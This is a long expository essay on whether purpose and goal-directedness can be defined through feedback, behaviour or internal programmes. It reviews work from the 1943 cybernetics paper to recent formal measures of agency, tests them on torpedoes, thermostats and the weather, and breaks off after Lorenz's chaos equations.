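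This restricted meaning deals with the old worry that purpose requires backward causation. At every moment the present difference in loudness sets the rudder, so the future collision does not pull the torpedo towards the ship. But Rosenblueth and colleagues went further and claimed that purpose is entirely independent of causality, which Nahas finds needlessly radical. Nahas thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of an object's internal workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour.

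### Does the definition let in too much?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that these definitions excluded almost nothing. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that a motionless object counts as behaving if the things around it move, since its relation to them changes. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related to each other in some way.

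A firework shows how broad this definition is. It supplies its own energy, and if it lands on the roof of a shed, it ends up in a definite position relative to the shed. This doesn't count as a goal only because nobody would interpret the flight as directed at the shed. That leaves the interpreter to decide what counts as a goal, which the definition was supposed to settle.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of Philosophy of Science (1950). Nahas quotes their central claim, that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from a study of the inside of the acting object. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or mechanical sensors and controls guided the car.

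The example also suggests a way to exclude the firework. The car turns left if the man runs left, but moving the shed before the firework goes up doesn't change where it lands. An observer can therefore test whether the behaviour depends on the supposed goal by seeing what happens when the goal moves, without opening up the car or the firework.

However, Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened their scheme in the reply. Nahas points out that they now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. An upright wheel with a weight on one side is a pendulum that comes to rest with the heavy side down. If it has a purpose, it is hard to see why the ball in the valley doesn't. The climate's recovery after an eruption could also count as purposeful. Dropping the requirement for an internal energy source therefore strengthened Taylor's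 complaint.

Taylor answered with his own account, based on desires and beliefs. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In the case of the driverless car, we naturally think of whoever installed the controls and wanted the man dead.

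On this account the weather has no purposes, because it has no desires. But a tadpole's development into a frog involves no desires either, and many biologists would call it goal-directed. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) explains that Ernest Nagel, whose conditions were meant to exclude the pendulum, made this criticism of a similar theory. Nagel saw no useful sense in which a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to be a frog.

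### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem. A cat may crouch at an empty mousehole. Its goal is plainly to catch a mouse, but it receives no signals from one and can't reach a definite position relative to one.

One possible answer is that the signal came earlier. The cat may have seen a mouse go in yesterday, and the 1943 paper requires only that signals from the goal arrive "at some time". But this doesn't help if the cat has never seen a mouse at that hole. Another answer is that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out, just as a torpedo in an empty sea would turn towards a ship that came within range. But the ball would also roll to a different place if the valley had a different shape, so this answer is incomplete without an account of which hypothetical responses show purpose.

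The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had proposed a similar theory of purpose decades before the 1943 paper, and had already met this difficulty. Nahas describes Perry's example of someone hunting for a pin. The person isn't looking for any particular pin and may keep hunting when there is none to find. Perry compared the hunt to a lock, and finding a pin to a key that would fit the lock but might not exist. To make sense of the hunt, he had to suppose a "propensity" inside the person, which Nahas thinks he never clearly explained. Appealing to a propensity also means no longer defining purpose by outward behaviour alone. Okasha thinks it is better to appeal directly to internal factors than to keep adding hypothetical behaviour.

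Scheffler's other problem was that the same behaviour may fit several goals. When the torpedo hits the ship, it also reaches the source of a noise and makes the sound in its two microphones equally loud. If a decoy made a noise like a ship's propellers, the torpedo would steer for the decoy, and we could describe this either as failing to reach the ship or as succeeding in reaching the noise. The navy that bought the torpedo would call it a failure because the navy wanted to hit the ship, but that doesn't show that the torpedo had the same goal.

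Experiments can settle part of this question. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them roughly constant, because researchers could change the plankton's depth with artificial lights. He distinguished this goal from the movement's function, which he took to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the biological benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but agrees that light is the main cue. An experiment with lamps can therefore show which quantity the plankton respond to, but the feedback account does not determine whether that quantity is their goal or only a guide to staying out of sight.

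### What makes a loop a feedback loop?

The two sides disagreed about whether feedback amounts to purpose, but Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that both had taken the concept of feedback more or less for granted. This leaves cases like the cup of tea unclear. Its temperature and heat loss affect each other in a loop, so it seems to count as negative feedback.

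The 1943 paper has a narrower definition, in which the error relative to a fairly specific goal controls the object's behaviour. This might exclude the tea, but only if we already know that room temperature is not its goal, so the definition cannot explain what it is to have a goal. Taylor offered a version that does not mention goals, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. This version is not circular, but it includes the tea again unless someone can say what "indirectly" rules out.

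A more promising way to separate the cases is to look for a part that carries the signal. If someone cut the wire between the torpedo's microphones and its rudder, the propellers would keep turning and the ship would keep making noise, but the noise would no longer affect the torpedo's course. The tea has no such part, because the temperature difference that corresponds to the error also drives the heat out. The same is true of the slope that moves the ball. But an investigator can't find the wire by recording only inputs and outputs, so this solution again means giving up the method of the 1943 paper.

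### Whose purpose is it?

Even if feedback can be defined, the torpedo's purpose may not be its own. According to Nahas, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the cyberneticians confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo serves the purposes of the people who build and fire it, just as a knife serves the purposes of a cook. It is more complicated than a knife and needs no help once it is in the water, but Jonas held that this does not give it purposes of its own.

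Perry had a related doubt about machines like thermostats. Their responses offset changes in their surroundings, but he saw no reason to say that they respond in order to offset them. He thought this could be said of an animal only if it can learn. An animal that tries one action after another until something works has a standard of success, which explains why it went on trying and kept the action that worked. The torpedo has only one way of correcting its course and would keep using it however often it failed.

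One could reply to Jonas that whether a thing has a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. The torpedo would still chase the ship if everyone who built it had died. People get many of their aims from parents and employers, and those aims are still theirs. But a person can adopt or reject an aim, and can be better or worse off as a result. It isn't clear that anything is good or bad for a torpedo, which is built to destroy itself when it reaches its target.

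A feedback system that arose in nature would avoid the objection about users, because nobody built it for anything. Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, defended negative feedback as an account of purpose on this basis. His defence includes a theory of natural signs, which nobody had to invent, as when smoke indicates fire. He argued that evolution explains how feedback systems adapted to their surroundings, and therefore things with purposes, come about, although evolution itself is neither a feedback system nor directed towards an end. He also examined why people find this explanation unsatisfying, given that chance can never be removed from it.

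The weather has no maker or user, so a storm cannot get a purpose from one, as a torpedo can. Any purpose it has must be its own. This makes purpose in the weather harder to establish, because there are no designer's plans to consult about what a storm is supposed to do.

### Endpoints and programmes

Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could talk about the goals of animal behaviour without seeming to believe that evolution follows a plan. Nahas notes that Pittendrigh distinguished between describing behaviour by its goal and explaining it by its goal, and regarded cybernetics as a major influence.

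The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the word a different meaning. He called a process teleonomic if a programme directs it towards a goal. In his mature view, as Okasha describes it, such a process stops at an endpoint, and an evolved programme contains the instructions for getting there. For example, a salmon's journey ends at the stream where it hatched, and a bacterium's movement ends where there is more oxygen. The programme is mainly genetic, though Mayr allowed for "open" programmes that an animal can modify by learning. Because the programme exists before the process starts, the goal doesn't need to act backwards in time.

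Mayr did not think that feedback was essential to goal-directedness. He thought it could make a process more accurate by correcting for disturbances, but that the programme starts the process and gives it a goal. He therefore disagreed with the 1943 paper about some cases. Okasha reports that Mayr wanted to count the workings of a clock as goal-directed, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded clocks.

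*The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) distinguishes sharply between a goal and an endpoint, using the weather as one example. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, and a fertilised egg develops into an adult, but Mayr thought it misleading to use the same word for both outcomes. Every process that natural laws bring about ends eventually, and we identify the endpoint only after the fact. Mayr called such processes "teleomatic". He also approved of an older suggestion by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought "teleological" too strong a word for the tendency of lifeless things towards a final state and proposed "finious" instead.

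A river flowing to the sea is on the same side of the division as the rainstorm. Gravity and the shape of the land take the water there, and no set of instructions specifies the sea as its destination. A hot stone cools to the temperature of the air without containing anything that specifies that temperature. The same reasoning applies to the climate after an eruption, since physical law determines the temperature at which its recovery stops. On Mayr's account, even a reliable recovery would be goal-directed only if a programme guided it.

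This division gives a clear answer about the weather, but the answer depends on what counts as a programme. Someone could argue that a riverbed is one, because it guides the water to the sea and was there before the water arrived. Mayr could reply that the bed doesn't contain coded instructions, but then his whole argument would depend on the difference between a code and a channel. Saying that the river merely obeys the laws of physics isn't enough, because a clock obeys them too. Nagel made this point against Mayr and added that the knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal.

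Nagel also objected that biologists judge whether behaviour is goal-directed without seeing a programme. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise something can differ from what makes it what it is. His own objection is that the genetic programme is at best a metaphor. Genes play a part in all the processes Mayr had in mind, but which genes are active often depends on conditions in the cell and its surroundings, so the genome is not simply a set of instructions that the rest of the organism carries out.

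### Two recent verdicts

Okasha concludes that attempts to define goals through observable behaviour have probably failed. None has managed to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl while also identifying one goal among several and allowing for a goal that is missing. He adds that people often don't show the persistence these theories emphasise. Someone may have a real aim, pursue it for an afternoon and then lose interest.

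Okasha also questions whether goal-directed processes have anything in common. Knowing how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a limb. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and he suggests that the category may reflect this habit. He thinks the category is most likely to be real if each such process depends on something inside the system that represents the goal. For example, the system could compare the represented goal with its actual state and then change that state.

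On this proposal, it is unclear which goals the torpedo has. Suppose its depth control compares the water pressure with the force of a spring, which the crew set for the depth they want, say five metres. The spring's setting looks like a simple representation of the goal. The steering has no such setting. It turns the torpedo towards the louder side and holds it straight when both sides are equally loud, and nothing in it represents a ship. The torpedo might therefore have the goal of running at five metres but not the goal of hitting anything, unless the steering's wiring counts as a representation.

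Nahas thinks the deeper mistake is using machines as the model for purpose. He credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with limiting the comparison to how machines and organisms relate to their surroundings. But he argues, partly following Jonas, that a goal must belong to an agent. People can give a tool a purpose only because they already have purposes of their own, so not all purposes can be given in this way. He finds the same fault in teleonomy, which is also an attempt to explain purpose without an agent.

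Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that they openly gave "teleological" a restricted meaning and never claimed to capture everything people mean by purpose. But Nahas argues that an account which leaves out the agent replaces the concept instead of explaining it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes, because the torpedo has negative feedback, that it has ends just as its makers do.

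His own proposal is that an agent pursues a way of life, through many activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. A cat's wait at an empty mousehole makes sense as part of how cats live, even though the cat catches nothing. Okasha's doubts apply here too, since an observer inclined to see purposes might also be inclined to see ways of life. But under this proposal, a storm's regular course from formation to decay would not be enough to make it an agent, because its activities would also have to form a life that it was pursuing.

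## A thermostat: are goals in the system or in the description?

A simple room thermostat compares the air temperature with the setting on its dial and switches a heater on or off. Like the torpedo's depth control, it has a part that corresponds to the goal. But people who agree about every detail of the mechanism still disagree about whether the thermostat has a goal at all, so it is a standard case for asking whether goals belong to systems or to our descriptions of them.

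In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed crediting a thermostat with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heater is on, and one goal, that the room should be all right. McCarthy admitted that this helps little with a single thermostat, which is easy to understand as a mechanism. But thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and describing them by their beliefs covers them all. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house became too hot, McCarthy considered whether the thermostat there wrongly believed that the upstairs was too cold, but the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

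The philosopher John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that this empties the word "belief" of its meaning. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. A theory that credits thermostats with beliefs has therefore lost the distinction it was supposed to explain. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and he saw nothing like this in a lump of metal on the wall. McCarthy's thermostat can at least be wrong, since a candle burning underneath it would put it in the "too hot" state in a freezing room. But Searle started from the very claim that McCarthy disputed, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already sure about thermostats. (Whether a thermostat has any experience is a separate question.)

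### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how we can predict a thing's behaviour rather than what the thing is made of. When we take what he called the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Most people would predict a chess program's next move this way.

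For Dennett, something has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. To keep this from including everything, he withheld the stance where a physical description predicts the behaviour equally well. His example in *True Believers* (1981) is the explanation that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction is correct, but we already knew that the lectern would stay put. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a similar point about a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to work out why it follows a parabola, whereas we can derive the parabola directly from Newton's laws.

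Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It is on a "knife edge" because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Dennett also pointed out that the thermostat's states have little to do with heat in particular, since the same mechanism with different attachments could control the level of water in a tank. As engineers added sensors and ways of acting, so that it could recognise shivering people and order fuel, it would work in fewer surroundings and its states would be tied more closely to rooms, people and fuel. Dennett saw no stage in this process at which real beliefs would first appear.

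Dennett denied that this makes beliefs and goals fictions. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. They would foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she placed an order, but they might never notice that she could have placed the same order by letter, with the same effect on the market. *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description gets some details wrong. For example, a picture might be described as "black and white stripes, with about one dot in a hundred out of place". Two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and Dennett thought there need be no further fact about which was right.

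### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. They assume a system that receives an input and produces an output at each time step. An observer describes it in two ways. As a device, it follows some rule that leads from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it has some goal and usually chooses the best action for reaching it. Each description is really a weighted collection, of possible rules in one case and possible goals in the other. The observer starts by giving the two collections equal odds, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

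probability of agent = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the behaviour given the collection of goals, and D is its probability given the collection of rules.

For example, a simplified thermostat has two readings, cold and warm, and two actions, heat and off, so there are four possible fixed rules. An observer gives the rules equal weight, then sees the thermostat heat the room whenever it is cold and switch off whenever it is warm. Only one rule fits, so D = 1/4. The observer also considers four goals: staying near the setting, getting away from it, being as hot as possible and being as cold as possible. Only one goal fits, so G = 1/4 and the probability of an agent is 1/2. More data would not change this, because the remaining rule and goal predict the same actions. If the observer had considered only the first two goals, G would be 1/2 and the probability of an agent would be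 2/3. The even probability therefore depends partly on which goals the observer considers.

Describing a system by its goal is more useful when the rules for its behaviour are complicated. Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's response can depend on its last move and on which of six kinds of cell is in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or more than 10¹⁴ possible rules, compared with only four possible goals, one for each balloon. They found that the agent description suited some paths better and the device description suited others, and that a triangle could occasionally change its goal and still count as an agent. They also cite the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, which can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical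 description of it would be a huge list of numbers, much longer than "it wants to win".

A more general version, which considers every possible computer program, has a problem. One such program consists of a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this can make everything look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so they suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but the observer, not the system, makes them.

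### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. They start with a policy, which gives the probability of each action for each input, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then measure how well they can predict the policy by assuming the system pursues that utility, compared with guessing at random.

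For the thermostat with two readings and two actions, let the utility be +1 if an action moves the room towards the setting and −1 if it moves it away. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how successful it is. Here, it is a policy that takes the correct action with some probability q, whatever the reading.
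2. Choose the value of q that best predicts the real thermostat. If the thermostat acts correctly a fraction p of the time, the best choice is q = p.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the thermostat's actual actions, and subtract the same quantity for a policy that chooses at random.

With logarithms to base 2, the result in bits per decision is

score = p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + 1

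A thermostat that is always right scores one bit, and one that acts at random scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that these are the limits for a single decision between two actions. They use natural logarithms, so their maximum is 0.69. In their example, a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, which is equivalent to 0.28 bits in the formula above.

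A thermostat that is always wrong also scores one bit. The score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident, and a consistently wrong thermostat probably has two wires swapped. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish it from one that is always right. Nothing scores above zero for an outcome it can't affect. If someone cut the wire to the heater, the thermostat would still click on and off, but its score for the room's temperature would fall to zero.

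A thermostat stuck on "heat" can score differently in different houses, though the device is the same. If half the readings are cold, it is right half the time and scores zero. If nine in ten are cold, it is right 90 per cent of the time and scores about 0.53 bits. If the utility is "as hot as possible" instead, it scores the full bit in both houses. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the circumstances can change the score of an almost identical policy, and that the score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. With four levels of heating instead of two, for example, the maximum would be two bits. If the utility can depend on a system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score.

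They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. The score fell to 21.4 when the goal was a strip of two squares and 16.8 when it was three, because the agent could more easily succeed by luck. With four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9. When the algorithm could search for the utility that fitted best, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the strip, so its behaviour also fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares.

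The same behaviour may fit several goals, and one of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems sharpens this old problem. If a system affects an outcome only through some intermediate step, it must score at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. A thermostat that affects the room only through the radiators must therefore score at least as high for having the radiators hot when the room starts cold, and cool when the room starts warm, as for having a comfortable room. We can't tell from the score alone which is the goal and which is only a means.

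### What if the heater cooled the room?

The stuck thermostat scores well because its house is nearly always cold. One way to rule out such luck is to change the conditions and see whether the system's behaviour adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would choose different prices if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

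Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it sets off to the left. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. In either case the mouse would do better to set off to the left. If it learns to do so over repeated trials, its choice depends on what its actions lead to.

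Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater is changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room was too cold, and the room would keep getting colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have wired it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error, since the training process adapts to its environment but the finished program no longer does.

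This makes Jonas's complaint about the torpedo more exact. The designers could adapt and the device can't, so its goal seems borrowed from them. But the test is also strict, because it excludes not only the thermostat but also an animal with a fixed reflex, unless we count the evolution of its species.

Kenton and colleagues represent the mouse's decision rule and the workings of its surroundings as separate variables, which they call mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms. One can draw essentially the same diagram of the mouse with or without them, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one version. MacDermott and colleagues' own score does not distinguish a system's true goals from those that merely fit its usual behaviour, but they accept that testing the system under changed conditions might.

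### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that there is nothing special about a system behaving as if it had a goal, at least within their mathematical framework. They assume that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist then invents an environment that the system might "believe" it is in, and a signal for success that the system can't observe. It is consistent to treat the system as if it had that goal and those beliefs if no other behaviour would make it more likely to succeed at least once.

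Every system's behaviour is optimal in some invented environment, because the theorist can choose one in which every behaviour is equally successful. A stricter test requires the behaviour to be the only optimal one in some environment, but McGregor and colleagues prove that this excludes only systems whose behaviour involves randomness. For any other system, the theorist can invent an environment where any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. Even a stuck thermostat passes if it is described as believing that it must heat continuously or fail. A random system fails because its behaviour is a mixture of fixed behaviours, and whenever the mixture is optimal, each of those is optimal too.

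They also prove a result about how the attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a lost hiker fires a flare and can't tell whether anyone saw it. If someone did, nothing she does next matters, so she should plan as if nobody did. Similarly, if a system is optimal for an environment now, after its next input and action it will be optimal for a version of that environment updated on that input and action and on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with an extra condition that comes from the goal. It can fail for systems with limited memory.

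McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which description is better or more natural, and that this leaves out an essential part of Dennett's view. The theorem doesn't refute Dennett, who never claimed that something is an agent merely because it can be described as one. But it does mean that we have to compare descriptions to distinguish the thermostat from the lectern.

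### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that a thermostat has agency only relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that each requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. We could draw the thermostat's around the dial and sensor, or include the heater. (Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we might count as part of the person or not.)
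- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether a system meets this condition depends on which causes we include in the description, as Kenton and colleagues themselves note about their test.
- An agent has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and we need some principle to dismiss that as meaningless.
- An agent adapts. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes its rule, and we have to decide which kind of change counts.

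Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. Their argument that a measurement needs these choices is convincing, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less so. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet whether a passenger is moving relative to a train is a fact anyone can check. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames, which would bring them close to Dennett.

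Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' describes only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, they replace the mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is as good as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero, which seems right, because the mouse's choices make no difference.

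Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a thermostat might have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, keeping its sensor at 20 degrees, or keeping the room between 19 and 21. Experiments could tell some of these goals apart, as Wright's lamps did with plankton, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. That doesn't rule out facts about the coarser ones. We can know, for example, that a thermostat responds to its sensor and not to the time of day.

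Researchers have looked for signs of goals inside AI systems, with mixed results. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to detect from a language model's internal activity whether its training had rewarded it at only a few points or throughout, a difference they connect with goal-directedness. The classifier had some success on models trained with a different set of problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But a network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so someone who ran the networks could probably have told the two groups apart.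 The result is better evidence about that way of reading weights than about whether the networks differed in their goals.

### The realist reply

A realist holds that a system either has goals or lacks them, whatever frame an observer chooses. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, complain that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. A realist would lose that objectivity by accepting frame-dependence, but the loss isn't an argument against the view. Kagan and colleagues also propose something to look for inside the system.

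They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states that depend on the past, but the rule it follows stays the same. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done. If Tₜ is the rule at time t, Iₜ the input and Rₜ the response, then apart from random noise

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

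where G describes how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough to make something one. A thermostat fails because it applies the same rule however often it has switched the heater on.

Kagan and colleagues classify on/off thermostats inconsistently, putting "classical" ones in Class I and "bang-bang" ones in Class II. Their simulated thermostat switches between two settings on a fixed timetable regardless of its input, as a timer does. McCarthy's thermostat doesn't fit in Class I, because it leaves the heater as it is when the temperature is within a degree of the setting. Whether the heater is on at exactly 20 degrees therefore depends on whether the room was recently colder or warmer.

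More seriously, the line between Class II and Class III depends on the description. The simplest Class III device they simulate is an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity. We could call this a changing rule, or we could equally call the sensitivity an internal state and G part of a fixed rule, which would put the component in Class II. Abel and colleagues say we have to make this same choice about adaptation, so the hierarchy is also frame-dependent.

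The realist has a better reply, which is that choosing a frame doesn't determine the result. Once we have decided what counts as the thermostat, its actions and their effects, it is a matter of fact whether the thermostat would behave differently if the heater cooled the room. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a related argument by Hill and colleagues, who warn against confusing goal-directed behaviour with what is supposed to explain it. The behaviour could be real even if nobody found it useful to explain it by a goal. It is still disputed whether some frames are better than others because of how the world is, or only because they suit us. Dennett's stockbroker example supports the realist to some extent, since the Martians' description of her is perfectly accurate but leaves out something true.

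### What the weather would have to supply

These tests were mostly designed with animals, robots and programs in mind, for which the inputs and outputs are fairly obvious. A thermostat has a case that marks its boundary, a sensor for input and a wire to the heater for output. For the weather, investigators have to choose the boundary, input and output themselves. They could treat the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles as the input, the heat that storms carry poleward as the action, and the later temperature difference as the outcome.

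| Test | What the investigator needs | What this means for the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A list of rules, a list of goals and a record of inputs and outputs | Comparing physics with an aim such as evening out temperatures |
| MacDermott and colleagues | An action, an outcome and a way to try out other policies | Altering how much heat the storms carry, which only a model allows |
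| Kenton and colleagues | A way to change what the actions lead to | Altering what the heat does when it arrives |
| McGregor and colleagues | Finite lists of inputs and actions, and the response to every sequence of inputs | Describing the weather in coarse steps, or using a computer model of it |

The last of these tests is too easy to pass, because any computer program without randomness, including a weather model, is the only optimal solution to some invented problem. By Orseau and colleagues' standard, daily weather looks like a device, because physics often predicts where tomorrow's storm will be and "It wants to even out temperatures" doesn't. The aim might work better as a summary of how much heat the whole atmosphere carries over a year, but it would have to compete with an equally short physical summary.

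The weather could score fairly high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Suppose storms reliably carry more heat when the temperature difference is large, and an investigator assigns high utility to reducing large differences and leaving small ones alone. The score could then reach one bit per decision if the heat flow is sorted into "strong" and "weak", or three bits if it is sorted into eight levels. But the investigator would also have to explain in what sense a weak flow was an option when the difference was large. The thermostat's maker could have wired it to do the opposite in the same room, but the atmosphere has no such wiring, although a planet that rotated at a different speed would carry a different amount of heat. A hot cup of tea could also get a high score if someone described its heat loss as an action.

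Kenton and colleagues' test is harder to pass. In a model where heat arriving near the poles somehow made them colder, the temperature difference that powers storms would grow. The storms would then probably carry even more heat poleward and make the difference larger still, much as the thermostat would keep running a heater that cooled the room. The thermostat passes the test once we include its designers, who would have wired it differently. Storms still fail when we include what produces them, because sunlight and a rotating planet would not have adapted to the change.

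## The atmosphere: do weather and climate regulate themselves?

A large volcanic eruption changes the weather on every day that follows. It also changes the statistics of the weather (the averages and the usual spread around them) and lowers the mean temperature of the Earth's surface. Some decades later, the statistics and the mean temperature will be almost what they would have been without the eruption, but the weather on any particular date will still be different. Whether the atmosphere recovers from a disturbance therefore depends on which of these we measure.

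### Nearby states that drift apart

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained why the details of the weather don't return. He studied a layer of fluid with a warm lower surface and a cool upper one, and reduced its motion to three equations:

dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the overturning motion, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Nothing in the equations is random, and the heating never varies. The equations allow steady overturning in either direction, but with these numbers both steady states are unstable. Lorenz solved the equations on a computer and found that the flow circled one steady state in widening loops, crossed over to the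 other, and then went back and forth at irregular intervals.

He noticed that each peak in Z almost exactly determined the next one, and wrote down an idealised version of the relationship for numbers between 0 and 1. A number M becomes 2M if it is below one half and 2 − 2M if it is above. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.796, 0.408, 0.816, 0.368, 0.736 and 0.528. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.128, but both stay between 0 and 1 however long the calculation continues.

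The three equations similarly combine divergence and confinement. When the motion is very strong, friction and heat loss weaken it faster than the heating can strengthen it, so every path ends up inside a bounded region. A small block of neighbouring starting states flattens into a thin sheet, so its volume shrinks to about 0.00007 of its original size during a typical loop, even as some of the states move further apart. Paths that start far away soon join the same pair of spiral surfaces, which form the attractor, and a path can move over these surfaces for ever without repeating.

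### The limit on forecasts

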